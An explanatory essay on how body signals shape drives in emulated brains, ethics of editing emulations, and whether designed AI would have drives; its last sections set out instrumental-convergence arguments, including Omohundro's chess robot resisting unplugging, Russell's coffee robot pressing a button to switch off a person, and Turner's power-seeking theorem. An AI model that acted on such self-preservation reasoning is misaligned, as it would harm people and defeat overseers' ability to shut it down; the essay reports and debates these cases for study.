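In 2001 Hugo Critchley, Christopher Mathias and Raymond Dolan reported that patients with this disease had subtly weaker emotional responses. But in 2004 a team including all three reported that such patients did well on tests of social and emotional judgement. The groups were necessarily small, and the disease develops slowly enough for the brain to adapt. An emulated person who woke in a body that never sweated or blushed would have had no time to adapt.

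Surgeons sometimes cause a more limited loss when they cut or clamp part of the sympathetic nerve chain in the chest, usually to treat sweaty hands. In the early 2000s a Finnish team tried this operation, called sympathectomy, on people with social phobia and reported less anxiety afterwards. The team did not compare it with sham surgery, so the patients' expectations could explain some of the improvement. The operation also reduces blushing and sweating, so people who feared others would notice these would have less to worry about, even if signals from the body played no direct part in their anxiety.

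The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposes that bodily reactions influence choices as well as feelings. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, when someone considers an option that went badly before, she has a learned bodily reaction, such as a sinking stomach, that discourages her from choosing it, sometimes before she can say why. He also proposes an "as-if" version, in which the brain imitates the reaction without involving the body.

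The best-known evidence comes from a card game experiment that Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported in 1997. Players chose from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Ten healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, when they couldn't yet explain what was wrong with it. Six patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal cortex had no such reaction and kept choosing badly.

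The sweating may have accompanied the players' knowledge instead of guiding it. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more detailed questions in 2004, players usually knew which decks were better by the time they began to choose well. In a 2001 study, people with high spinal injuries did about as well at the game as uninjured people. Live feedback from the body therefore doesn't seem essential for this kind of choice. Damasio's "as-if" version could still be right, but it takes place in the brain, so a faithful brain model would already include it.

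### Leptin, testosterone and GLP-1

The effects of hormones on drives are clearer than those of nerve signals, partly because doctors can replace a missing hormone and see the effect. A few children are born unable to make working leptin, a hormone that signals to the brain how much energy the body has stored. Their weight is normal at birth, but they soon become constantly hungry and very obese.

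Sadaf Farooqi, Stephen O'Rahilly and colleagues at Cambridge described the first treatment in 1999. A nine-year-old girl who weighed 94 kilograms received daily leptin injections for a year and lost 16 kilograms, nearly all of it fat. At a test meal where she could eat as much as she liked, she ate 42% less than before treatment. In 2002 the team reported that three such children ate 45% to 84% less at test meals after treatment.

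Leptin also changed how attractive food looked. In 2007 the same group tested two young patients before and after a week of injections. Before treatment, pictures of favourite foods made them want to eat even just after a meal. Afterwards the pictures did so only when they were hungry, as in other people.

Very few patients were studied because the condition is so rare, and they knew they were receiving treatment. But the changes were very large and came quickly, so expectation is an unlikely explanation. The treatment also stopped working for some periods, probably because the children's immune systems had made antibodies to the injected leptin. This is strong evidence that the lack of one hormone from outside the brain can cause overwhelming hunger. An emulation of a healthy person would probably develop similar hunger if its body simulator failed to send a leptin signal.

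Testosterone has a comparable effect on sexual desire. In 2013 Joel Finkelstein and colleagues reported giving 198 healthy men a drug that shuts down their own testosterone production, and a gel that contained either no testosterone or one of four doses. Over 16 weeks, desire fell most in the men who received the least testosterone. A second group of 202 men received the same treatments plus a drug that stops the body converting testosterone into oestradiol, a form of oestrogen. Comparing the two groups suggested that a lack of either hormone reduces sexual function.

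The researchers assigned each man's dose at random, so the hormones probably caused the difference. But they recruited the two groups separately, which weakens the evidence about oestradiol, and some men may have guessed from side effects such as hot flushes that their hormones were low.

Testosterone seems to affect sexual desire more than mood. Peter Schmidt and colleagues suppressed testosterone in 20 healthy men and reported in 2004 that the men's interest in sex fell, but only a small minority became depressed. Emulated men whose body model lacked testosterone might therefore lose interest in sex, and a few might also become depressed.

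Drugs that imitate GLP-1, a hormone the intestine releases after a meal, reduce appetite. In 2017 John Blundell and colleagues reported a trial of one of these drugs, semaglutide, in 30 people with obesity. Each took it for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12. On semaglutide they ate 24% less over a day of unrestricted meals, felt less hungry and had fewer cravings. Semaglutide often causes nausea, which can suppress appetite and reveal who is taking the drug. But many people continue to eat less after the nausea passes.

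The effects may extend beyond food. In a trial that Christian Hendershot and colleagues published in 2025, 48 adults with alcohol use disorder took low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide drank less in a laboratory test and reported less craving. They drank on about as many days as before, but had fewer drinks on those days.

An earlier trial of a related drug, exenatide, found no overall reduction in heavy drinking days among 127 patients. Patients with obesity seemed to benefit, while those who were not overweight seemed to get worse, though the researchers had not designed the trial to compare these groups. It is too early to say that GLP-1 drugs weaken cravings in general.

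The trials are also weak evidence of what natural GLP-1 does at normal levels. The body breaks down most of its own GLP-1 within minutes, whereas half of a semaglutide dose remains after a week. A body model that let GLP-1 build up like this might suppress appetite even if everything else in it was correct.

### How detailed must a virtual body be?

Sandberg and Bostrom expect body chemistry to be "relatively simple" to model, but say it would be harder if the model had to represent how proteins interact. Humans have about 650,000 such interactions, by one estimate. They suggest that simple models of nutrients and hormones could be enough for a realistic response to hunger and eating.

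*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* distinguishes an "adequate" body, which supplies enough of the right information for the emulation to function and act, from a "convincing" one, which feels nearly the same as the original. It argues that early emulations need only an adequate body. The spinal injury studies suggest that this distinction matters, since a person can respond sensibly to danger while reporting that fear no longer feels the same.

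Sandberg similarly told Gizmodo that an emulation without butterflies in the stomach would experience being scared differently. He doesn't expect much difficulty in computing hormone levels or mapping which neurons have receptors for them. He said the "headache" is working out what controls hormone production.

The testosterone trial is an example of the problem he means. Testosterone affects desire partly through oestradiol, which the body makes from it, and the brain helps control testosterone production through the pituitary gland. A body simulator that stored one fixed number for testosterone would miss both processes. A computer could easily do the extra calculations, but someone would have to know which ones to include.

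Gut bacteria may be harder to include. According to Gizmodo, the neuroscientist John Cryan thinks they probably influence the brain through nerves, hormones and the immune system. Sandberg doesn't expect them to be critical to a working emulation, but he thinks it would be wrong to assume they are irrelevant. He suggests that people could test this before anyone is uploaded, by changing their own gut bacteria and observing the effects.

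Damasio disagrees more fundamentally, arguing in *The Strange Order of Things* (2018) that feelings arise from a continuous exchange between the nervous system and a living body. He finds mind uploading implausible. The leptin and testosterone evidence supports his view that this exchange matters, but it doesn't show that the body must be alive, because the children's brains responded to injected leptin. For functional drives, the source of a signal seems to matter less than whether it arrives in the right amount at the right time. These cases don't show whether simulated signals could produce feelings.

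A brain scan also leaves out part of the nervous system. Sandberg and Bostrom note that circuits in the spinal cord learn during life, and they raise a similar concern about the clusters of nerve cells that help control the organs. The cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, so including it would add almost no work to the scanning and simulation. If the builders used a generic cord instead, the copy might be virtually paralysed for months of its own time while the brain and cord adapted to each other. During that time, its emotions might resemble those of Hohmann's patients.

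### One brain with different hungers

A simple mathematical model makes it possible to work out how the same brain would behave with different body signals. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body's state as a list of quantities, such as blood glucose and temperature, each with an ideal level called a set point. Drive measures how far the body is from all its set points:

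D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

Here hᵢ is the present level of quantity i, hᵢ* is its set point, and H is the whole list of levels. The numbers n and m control how steeply drive rises as the gaps grow. If an outcome changes the body by an amount K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

Suppose the body regulates only its energy level, which has a set point of 100. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the gap between the level and the set point. At level 80, the gap is 20 and the drive is 400. A meal worth 10 raises the level to 90, where the drive is 100, so the reward, which is the drop in drive, is 300. For someone nearly full, at level 95, the same meal raises the level to 105. The gap is 5 before and after, so the reward is zero.

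Under the formula, the brain must wait for a meal's effect on the body, K, before it can calculate the reward, but digestion is slow. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain immediately estimates this effect from taste and smell, and uses the estimate in place of K.

They support this with an experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. The animals learned to use a new key when it delivered water to their mouths, but not when the same amount went directly into their stomachs. But water satisfied their thirst by either route, so learning to seek water and satisfying thirst depended on different signals. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the same model to animals that need salt.

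Suppose the woman's brain has been copied perfectly but her body simulator is faulty. Whatever she eats, the energy signal stays at 100 in one version and at 0 in another. The table gives the reward for a meal worth 10, calculated first from the change in the signal and then from the benefit her brain expects when she tastes the food.

| Energy signal | Drive before the meal | Reward from the change in the signal | Reward from the taste |
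|---|---|---|---|
| Working, at 80 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Working, at 95 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Clamped at 100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Stuck at 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 1,900 |

With the signal clamped at 100, the woman is never hungry. Eating does nothing for her, or is slightly unpleasant, because her brain expects the food to take her above the set point. With the signal stuck at 0, she is always as hungry as the signal can make her, and food never relieves her hunger. If only the change in the signal counts toward reward, she gradually learns that eating is pointless, even though her brain is receiving a signal that she is starving. If taste counts, every mouthful is highly rewarding and she never has a reason to stop. This second outcome is much closer to what happened to the children without leptin.

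A fault in one signal can also disrupt other drives. Suppose her energy signal works and stands at 80, but her thirst signal is stuck 100 units from its set point. Her drive is √(20⁴ + 100⁴), or about 10,008, before the meal and √(10⁴ + 100⁴), or about 10,000.5, after it. The reward for eating falls from 300 to about 7.5. She would seem to have lost her appetite, although nothing was wrong with her brain or her energy signal.

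Real hunger has no single energy level or fixed set point, and experiments on hypothalamic hunger neurons suggest that relief from hunger is only part of why animals eat. The exact numbers therefore mean little, but they show how one copied brain could have a normal appetite, no appetite or an endless one, depending on the body model.

A copied brain would also have habits it had learned in its old body. Keramati and Gutkin describe animals that received a daily injection of alcohol after a particular cue. At first the alcohol lowered their temperature, but over eight days they learned to counteract the drop in advance. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal.

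People and other animals similarly release insulin, which lowers blood glucose, when they are about to eat. The woman's copy would probably still signal for insulin at the sight of lunch. If the virtual body released the insulin but the virtual food supplied no glucose, she might be hungrier after the meal than before.

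## Removing or adjusting drives in an emulated brain

An operator could deliberately change the woman's appetite, just as a faulty body simulator could change it by accident. As before, the copy's state X changes by a rule F under inputs I, and an operator could alter any of the three. Holding her energy signal at a healthy level alters an input, raising dopamine around certain cells alters the state, and deleting a group of neurons or making a receptor stop responding alters the rule.

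These changes differ in how long they last. Clamping a signal leaves the hunger circuits intact, so hunger should return when the clamp is removed. A one-time change to the brain's state may fade, because the rest of the brain still follows the old rule and may pull the altered value back. Deleted cells stay missing until someone restores them from a saved copy, and the brain may have adapted to their absence by then.

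### Choosing whom to copy

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expects fairly little editing. He describes a future economy in which emulations, or "ems", do most of the work. An em has the mental habits of the person it copies, and because brains remain poorly understood, nobody can usefully reorganise an emulated brain "beyond a limited set of tweaks". Employers therefore get the workers they want mainly by choosing whom to scan. They can copy one em any number of times, so about a thousand people could supply most of the workforce. Hanson expects competition to favour people who are smart, conscientious, agreeable and not neurotic, and who will work perhaps 12 hours a day.

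Hanson's ems keep most human drives. According to *Reason*'s review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, they still look for lovers and friends but never feel hunger or intense pain. Hanson also thinks some ems might have their sexual desire suppressed, "as in eunuchs". Hunger and sexual desire depend heavily on signals from the body, so an operator might reduce them through the virtual body without changing the brain model. Removing the wish for company would probably be harder.

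Another economist, Bryan Caplan, accepts that employers would choose whom to copy but thinks they would choose differently. He asks why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Caplan (2016) argues in another post that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them. In a shorter Econlib assessment, he adds that ems with ordinary human psychology would probably do terrible things to the biological humans around them. That would give owners another reason to prefer docile ones.

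In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that workers have always varied in how hard they work and how much they submit. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week but were still recognisably human. He also says that threats of pain help only with routine physical work. Caplan answers that modern employers avoid using pain because free workers would quit, which an enslaved em couldn't do.

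In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson says the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like, and he challenges Caplan to name any who are. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he says the first scans would destroy the brain. The first people scanned would therefore agree to it only if they expected decent treatment as ems, unless someone killed them against their will.

Hanson has better evidence about present-day jobs, but it comes mostly from people who could leave and who worked for pay, status or their families. It doesn't show how well someone would work if the wish to obey replaced those motives, and Caplan offers no evidence that such a person would be productive.

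Hanson's "limited set of tweaks" may also do more than the phrase suggests. A commenter on Caplan's review proposed keeping an em's intellect and removing its self-awareness. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that produces self-awareness and could be cut out while the rest kept working. But some drives and moods do seem to be controllable from small parts of the brain, such as the hunger neurons in mice and the spot where an electrode made a Parkinson's patient despair.

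### Adjusting moods and testing loyalty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, expects an emulation's moods to be easy to change. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argues that operators could adjust how good or bad an emulation feels with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. We therefore can't tell how a hard-working emulation would feel by imagining ourselves in its place. In an unregulated market, its owners would choose whichever mood made it most productive.

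Nobody knows which mood that would be. Bostrom thinks it could be joyful eagerness, in which case the emulations might live very well. But it could also be a sullen or anxious concentration on avoiding mistakes. People may be cheerful partly because cheerfulness made our ancestors popular, and an employer might not need that.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) considers what competition might do over a longer period. Uploads might pay to use specialised modules for arithmetic, language or even personal decisions, and gradually stop using their own abilities. Those who still spent time on love, play, art or friendship could lose out to those who only worked. Bostrom doesn't claim that this will happen. Human abilities may work well only together, which could prevent it. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the part that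 makes decisions. If drives are equally interdependent, removing one could damage the others.

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how experimenters might look for useful edits without understanding the brain. They would make thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, alter each to mimic a drug, an operation or a genetic change, and keep the versions that perform best. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. The method works only because the experimenters can delete the failures and reuse the computing power.

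Experimenters could select for loyalty in a similar way, without editing the emulation. They would put copies of a saved emulation through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the software directly. If the copies proved trustworthy, any further copy from the same saved state would start with the same motives. To stop experience from changing those motives, the experimenters would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work. This depends on finding people who would accept deletion. Shulman thinks such people exist, because some philosophers and others already believe that having a sufficiently similar successor is as good as surviving.

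### Switching off pain

Shulman's method would produce large numbers of damaged minds. If one edit in a thousand helped, each success would come with 999 other edited copies, many of them confused or distressed. Whether that matters morally depends partly on whether emulations feel anything, which the philosophical arguments do not settle.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes assuming that an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original, and treating it accordingly. An experimenter who wouldn't operate on a mouse without an anaesthetic shouldn't do the equivalent to an emulated mouse. Preventing pain should be easier in software in one respect, because a programmer could block the output of the pain system completely and without a drug's side effects. But the block would protect the animal only if it covered every system involved in suffering,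 and Sandberg warns that there may be some we don't know about.

MercatorNet quotes Sandberg's argument that if it is wrong to let a biological patient die, it is also wrong to switch off a human emulation in the same condition. Deleting failed emulations, which Shulman's method requires, would then be forbidden, and failed edits could leave many emulated "patients" who needed care indefinitely.

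Under the standards Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, an operator couldn't justify an exhausting life for the woman's copy by editing her to agree to it and be content. They tentatively suggest that designing a mind to have particular motives is not wrong in general. But they don't think its consent is enough to protect it, because the designer may have engineered the consent too. They also think designers should try not to make minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

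### What people lose along with a drive

Disease, injury and unusual genes have removed something like a drive from some living people. These cases are the best available evidence about what else might change if a drive were deleted from an emulated person, which nobody has done. But most of the changes were cruder than a software edit, since a stroke or tumour destroys whatever cells it reaches. Some also began in childhood, when the brain can adapt more easily.

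#### Fear

S.M. is an American woman with a rare genetic disease that destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. In 2011 Justin Feinstein, Damasio and colleagues reported trying to frighten her with snakes, spiders, a haunted house and horror films. She had always said she hated snakes, but in a pet shop she held one and repeatedly asked to touch the more dangerous ones. She showed no fear at any point. Films meant to make her happy, sad or disgusted had their normal effect, and her intelligence and language were largely intact.

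She had lost more than an unpleasant feeling, however. After a man held a knife to her throat in a park, she went back there the next day. In a laboratory test she could say which colour came before a loud horn, but unlike other people's, her palms didn't sweat when she saw it. She stood unusually close to strangers. She also struggled to recognise fear in photographs of faces, partly because she didn't look at the eyes. When researchers told her to look there, she recognised it normally, but she needed reminding each time.

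S.M. could still feel some fear. In 2013 Feinstein's team asked her and two other women with similar amygdala damage to inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation, and all three panicked. Deleting the amygdala from the woman's copy might make her careless around strangers but leave her able to panic. It's uncertain whether the deletion would remove her fear of being switched off, because that fear depends on understanding what the operator could do.

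#### Pain

In 2006 James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and colleagues described six children in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. Mutations had disabled a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerves need. The children could feel touch, warmth, cold and pressure, and they seemed to have normal intelligence. But all six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them, and most had broken bones. Another boy, whose case prompted the research, used to walk on hot coals for an audience, and died in his early teens after jumping off a roof.

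Much of this harm comes from having a body that can be damaged. In a virtual room where nothing can injure it, a copy might lose little by feeling no pain. But it might judge other people's pain less accurately. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues reported in 2006 that 12 patients born without pain underestimated how much an injury hurt when they couldn't see or hear the victim's reaction. When they could see the victim's face, their judgements were mostly normal.

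One woman seems to have been born with something close to the edit that an operator would want. In 2019 Cox and colleagues described a 66-year-old Scottish woman who needed almost no pain relief after surgery and sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled it. She also reported very little anxiety or fear. Two genetic changes had raised her levels of anandamide, a chemical made by the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She had worked as a teacher and raised a family, and the main drawbacks were unnoticed injuries and memory lapses. A single case can't show that the same change would suit another brain, but it suggests that a person can live an otherwise normal life without much pain or worry.

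#### Feelings that guide choices

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Damasio described an accountant known as E.V.R., whose surgery for a brain tumour at 35 had left him with frontal damage like that of the patients who chose badly in Damasio's card game. His intelligence remained well above average, and he performed normally on standard tests of memory and reasoning. But he lost one job after another, went bankrupt in a business venture that others had warned him against, and divorced twice. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing menus, seating plans and how busy each place was.

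In his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, Damasio describes a similar patient, Elliot, who could list many ways to handle a social problem and predict their consequences, then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio thinks this was because the options no longer felt good or bad to him. If he is right, an operator who flattened a copy's emotions to make it more rational might get a worker who passed every test but couldn't make everyday decisions, such as where to have lunch.

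But the damage may have affected learning as well as feeling. The bad decks in the card game pay well at first, so players have to abandon an early preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported in 2005 that when they reordered the cards to remove that early advantage, patients with similar damage played about as well as healthy people. An edit that reduced feelings but preserved this kind of learning might do less harm.

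#### Wanting anything at all

People with akinetic mutism are awake and not paralysed, but they hardly move or speak. One of Damasio's patients developed it after a stroke damaged the inner surfaces of her frontal lobes. She lay in bed with a blank expression, though her eyes could follow a moving object and she would sometimes say her name if coaxed. Months later, when she had recovered, she said that she had not felt trapped or frightened, and that she had "really had nothing to say".

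Akinetic mutism resembles the condition of mice without dopamine, and dopamine may be involved in some patients. In 1981 Elliott Ross and R. Malcolm Stewart described a person with akinetic mutism from damage to the hypothalamus who improved on drugs that activate dopamine receptors. So restoring a chemical signal may help some patients who lack motivation, even when the damaged tissue can't be repaired.

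From the early 1980s, the neurologist Dominique Laplane described a milder condition, usually caused by damage deep in both halves of the brain. His patients could be idle for hours without getting bored, but they often did a task well when asked. This gives some support to both economists. A copy that wanted almost nothing could perhaps do short tasks on command, as Caplan's robot-like ems would, but it would be poorly suited to the jobs Hanson has in mind, in which workers have to notice what needs doing.

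### Checking an edited copy

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes a way to check copied brains that could be adapted to check edited ones. It defines fidelity as how closely a model's behaviour matches that of the original person, and proposes measuring it with a large set of tests. Some compare brain activity, such as how often neurons fire and how closely they synchronise. Others compare memory, planning, language, movement, social understanding and recall of personal events. Matching the original person's results matters more than scoring highly, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia.

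An edited copy should differ from the original in one respect and match it in the others. The best comparison would be an unedited copy from the same saved state, in the same surroundings. Because brains are noisy, a tester would need several runs of each and could calculate, for every test,

d = (average of edited runs − average of unedited runs) / s,

where s is the standard deviation, or typical spread, among the unedited runs. Suppose an edit reduces a fear score from 60 to 36, with a spread of 6, and a memory score from 50 to 49, with a spread of 4. Then d is −4 for fear and −0.25 for memory. The edit has greatly reduced fear, and the change in memory is small compared with ordinary variation.

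The choice of tests matters because some fail to detect problems that are serious in everyday life. Linssen and Koene's examples include the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must notice that a sorting rule has changed. E.V.R. did well on that test even though he was struggling badly in his daily life. Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess found a better test for such problems in 1991, when they sent three patients with frontal injuries to do a list of errands in a shopping street. The patients did well on many laboratory tests, but on the street they broke rules and left errands undone.

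Suppose an operator wants to make the woman's copy less afraid of being switched off. The human cases suggest what else to test.

| Test | If the edit worked cleanly | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her that the operator may switch her off | She understands but is less distressed | She doesn't care what happens to her at all |
| Pair a sound with a new danger | She learns to avoid the danger | She can describe the danger but walks into it |
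| Show her a frightened face | She recognises the fear | She misses it unless told where to look |
| Give her a free day and several errands | She plans the day and finishes them | She compares options for hours or does nothing |
| Tell her that one of her children is ill | She is as worried as before | She knows she should care but doesn't |

Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. Passing the tests would not show what the copy felt. Testing also raises a moral problem, because every unedited run used for comparison might be a person who is afraid of being switched off.

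### Drift without an edit

A copy's drives could also drift without anyone editing them, as ordinary experiences gradually change its state X while the rule F stays the same. Linssen and Koene expect needs, desires and goals to shift after someone leaves a biological body, so they suggest giving the first tests immediately after the upload.

Running speed could cause drift by changing how often the copy hears from other people. At 1,000 times human speed, the woman would live through about 11 months while her children slept for eight hours. She might come to think about them less, as people sometimes do after a long separation, even though her attachment circuits worked perfectly. Her body simulator would have to run faster too. If it stayed at ordinary speed, a signal that normally reached her brain 20 minutes after a meal would seem to take two weeks. Engineers could correct this fault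 in the inputs.

An emulation's surroundings matter as well. In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, Dourado argues that human minds fit the Paleolithic world and already cope badly with sitting indoors at desks. He is objecting to Hanson's forecast that artificial intelligence will most likely arrive through brain emulation. Whether emulations would go mad is speculation, but isolation alone can disturb a healthy brain. In the early 1950s, researchers at McGill University paid students to lie in a small room with little to see, hear or touch. Many had trouble concentrating, some hallucinated, and few stayed more than two or three days. Later experiments suggested that the volunteers' expectations caused part of the effect. Even in pleasant surroundings, an emulation would change with age, since Hanson expects emulations to become, within a few subjective centuries, too inflexible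 to compete.

To separate drift from the effects of an edit, a tester could run edited and unedited copies both in ordinary company and in fast isolation. Suppose the woman's concern for her children starts at 90 on some scale. If it falls to 60 in isolation in both copies, isolation caused the fall. If it falls to 60 in the unedited copy and 30 in the edited one, but stays at 90 for both in company, the edit made her more vulnerable to isolation, which a test on the first day would have missed.

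Undoing the edit would bring her concern back only to 60, because isolation would still have reduced it from 90. More contact with her children might raise it further. The operator could also restore the state saved on the first day, but she would lose every memory she had formed since.

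## Artificial minds designed without human drives

Someone who designs an artificial mind from scratch starts with no human drives, rather than having to remove them from an emulated brain. If hunger depends on particular neurons, receptors and hormones, a machine with nothing that performs their functions should never get hungry, however clever it is. The same reasoning applies to fear, jealousy and the wish to dominate others.

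### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped both. A designed machine could apply the same ingenuity to any goal. Pinker's example is the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat. In an earlier text, which Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes, he accuses pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

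The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun reached the same conclusion in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal survive but don't make it want to dominate. Animals evolved survival instincts through natural selection, which AI systems never went through. Zador and LeCun note that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, whereas males fight over mates. They think dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The comparison is loose, since male and female elephants differ in more than one hormone. But the case of S.M., who lost most of her fear and kept her intelligence, gives some support to the general point.

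Bostrom is far more worried about AI than these three, but he agrees with their starting point. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he calls it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent values for its own sake. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. An intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring because it would have evolved, but an AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom thinks such an AI would be easier to build than one with human values. He treats emulations separately because they might inherit the motives of the people they copy.

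### Survival as a means to an end

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives" unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, uses the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot will try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't play chess when it is switched off. It will try to get more computing power and energy to help it play, and it won't care whom it hurts. It will also protect its goals, because a version of itself with different goals might give up chess.

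An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks only because it helps to reach another goal. Some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, are useful for almost any final goal that extends into the future. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a small example in an online debate with Zador and LeCun about their article. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is a chance p that a person will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. If the coffee is worth 1, its expected reward is

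- 1 − p if it leaves the person alone
- 1 if it presses the button.

Pressing the button is better no matter how small p is. Russell's point was that nobody had given the robot any hatred, love of power or survival instinct.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result about planners of this kind. Suppose, for example, that being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets a machine choose among three others. If we know nothing about the machine's goal and assign the four outcomes random values, the best one requires staying on three times out of four. If staying on offers 99 outcomes instead of three, the best one requires it 99 times out of 100. But the theorem applies to a planner that always finds the best course of action, and training may produce machines that don't plan like that.

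This is a claim about behaviour, and it doesn't require the system to feel hunger or fear. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. People have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but we would not normally say they have a drive to do it.

An instrumental goal should also disappear when it stops being useful. If the chess robot learned that an identical robot would take its place and play just as many games, it would have no reason to resist being unplugged. Bostrom notes that software able to copy itself may care little about the survival of any particular copy. The woman's copy, by contrast, might still fear the off switch even after hearing that a perfect duplicate would take care of her children.

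#### Would designers let it happen?

In the debate, LeCun accepted that a badly designed robot might behave as Russell described, but thought that only foolish designers would build one. Designers could include a penalty, h, for harming someone. The robot would then compare 1 − p with 1 − h and leave the person alone whenever h was larger than p. LeCun compared leaving out such safeguards to building a car without brakes. He also said that the robot's interest in survival would end once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers could correct an objective when problems appeared. Zador argued that attacking people would rarely be the best plan for a robot that wasn't all-powerful, because they would fight back.

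Russell replied that companies already give machines the wrong objectives. LeCun himself had mentioned that Facebook used to maximise clicks and had to stop. The penalty also protects people only from harms someone thought to include, which is a bigger problem for a machine that can find plans its designers never imagined.

LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker motives than built-in ones. Otherwise, he argued, orangutans would try to dominate one another. Orangutans do show that an intelligent animal can get by without seeking power. But they may gain little from power in the forest, or not plan far enough ahead to want it.

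Pinker answers the worry about badly specified goals differently. He says that people able to design an all-powerful AI would test it before giving it control of the world, and that an AI able to rewire brains would understand what its makers had meant. The second point fits poorly with his own argument that being smart is not the same as wanting something, which implies that a machine could understand its makers perfectly and still not care what they meant.

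Byrnes takes a position between these camps in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, an update to his series on AIs that work like brains. He thinks instrumental convergence comes mainly from preferences about what happens weeks or months ahead, because that gives investments time to pay off. A machine that cared only about its next sentence would gain nothing from collecting resources. Developers could try to build only machines like that, but Byrnes expects they would lose to competitors whose machines pursue long-term results.

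### Byrnes's three kinds of drive

Pinker, Zador and LeCun describe drives that a designed mind could lack. Byrnes also asks which drives it would have. In his theory, the steering subsystem sends reward signals that train the rest of the brain, so an AI built on the same plan would need a reward function too. His example is MuZero, a game-learning program that would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. Programmers therefore have to put something in the reward function, and Byrnes sorts the possibilities into three groups.

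| Kind of drive | Examples | Do people have it? | Would a designed mind have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Perhaps curiosity, and an interest in human speech and activity | Yes | Probably, at least early in training |
| Other human drives | Compassion, guilt, hunger, pain, fear of spiders | Yes | Only if researchers work out how it operates and developers include it |
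| New drives | Increasing a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | No | If the developers choose it |

A newly built learner may need a drive for curiosity because it knows nothing, so it can't yet work out that exploring is worthwhile. Once it knows more, it could look for information because information helps with other tasks, and curiosity would then be an instrumental goal instead of a drive. Byrnes suspects curiosity alone wouldn't be enough, since a machine might spend all its time finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. Human newborns seem to have brainstem circuits that direct their attention to faces and voices, and he expects an AI to need something similar.

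One reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might come from the cortex's organisation rather than from the steering subsystem. Byrnes answered that signals from the cortex certainly help to calculate the reward, and that assigning a shared circuit to one subsystem or the other can be somewhat arbitrary. The answer could matter to a designer, because if curiosity is part of how the learning subsystem learns, nobody could switch it off without also changing the learning.

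#### The argument from sociopaths

Byrnes thinks intelligence doesn't require social instincts, and his main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths. He has known a couple well, and they understood language, science and other people, and could carry out elaborate plans. Such people can correctly say what is fair or honourable, but fairness and honour don't motivate them. Byrnes argues that if an AI could do everything a high-functioning sociopath can, we would certainly call it generally intelligent. He adds that people with autism, people with schizophrenia and S.M. are all generally intelligent, although their social drives differ greatly.

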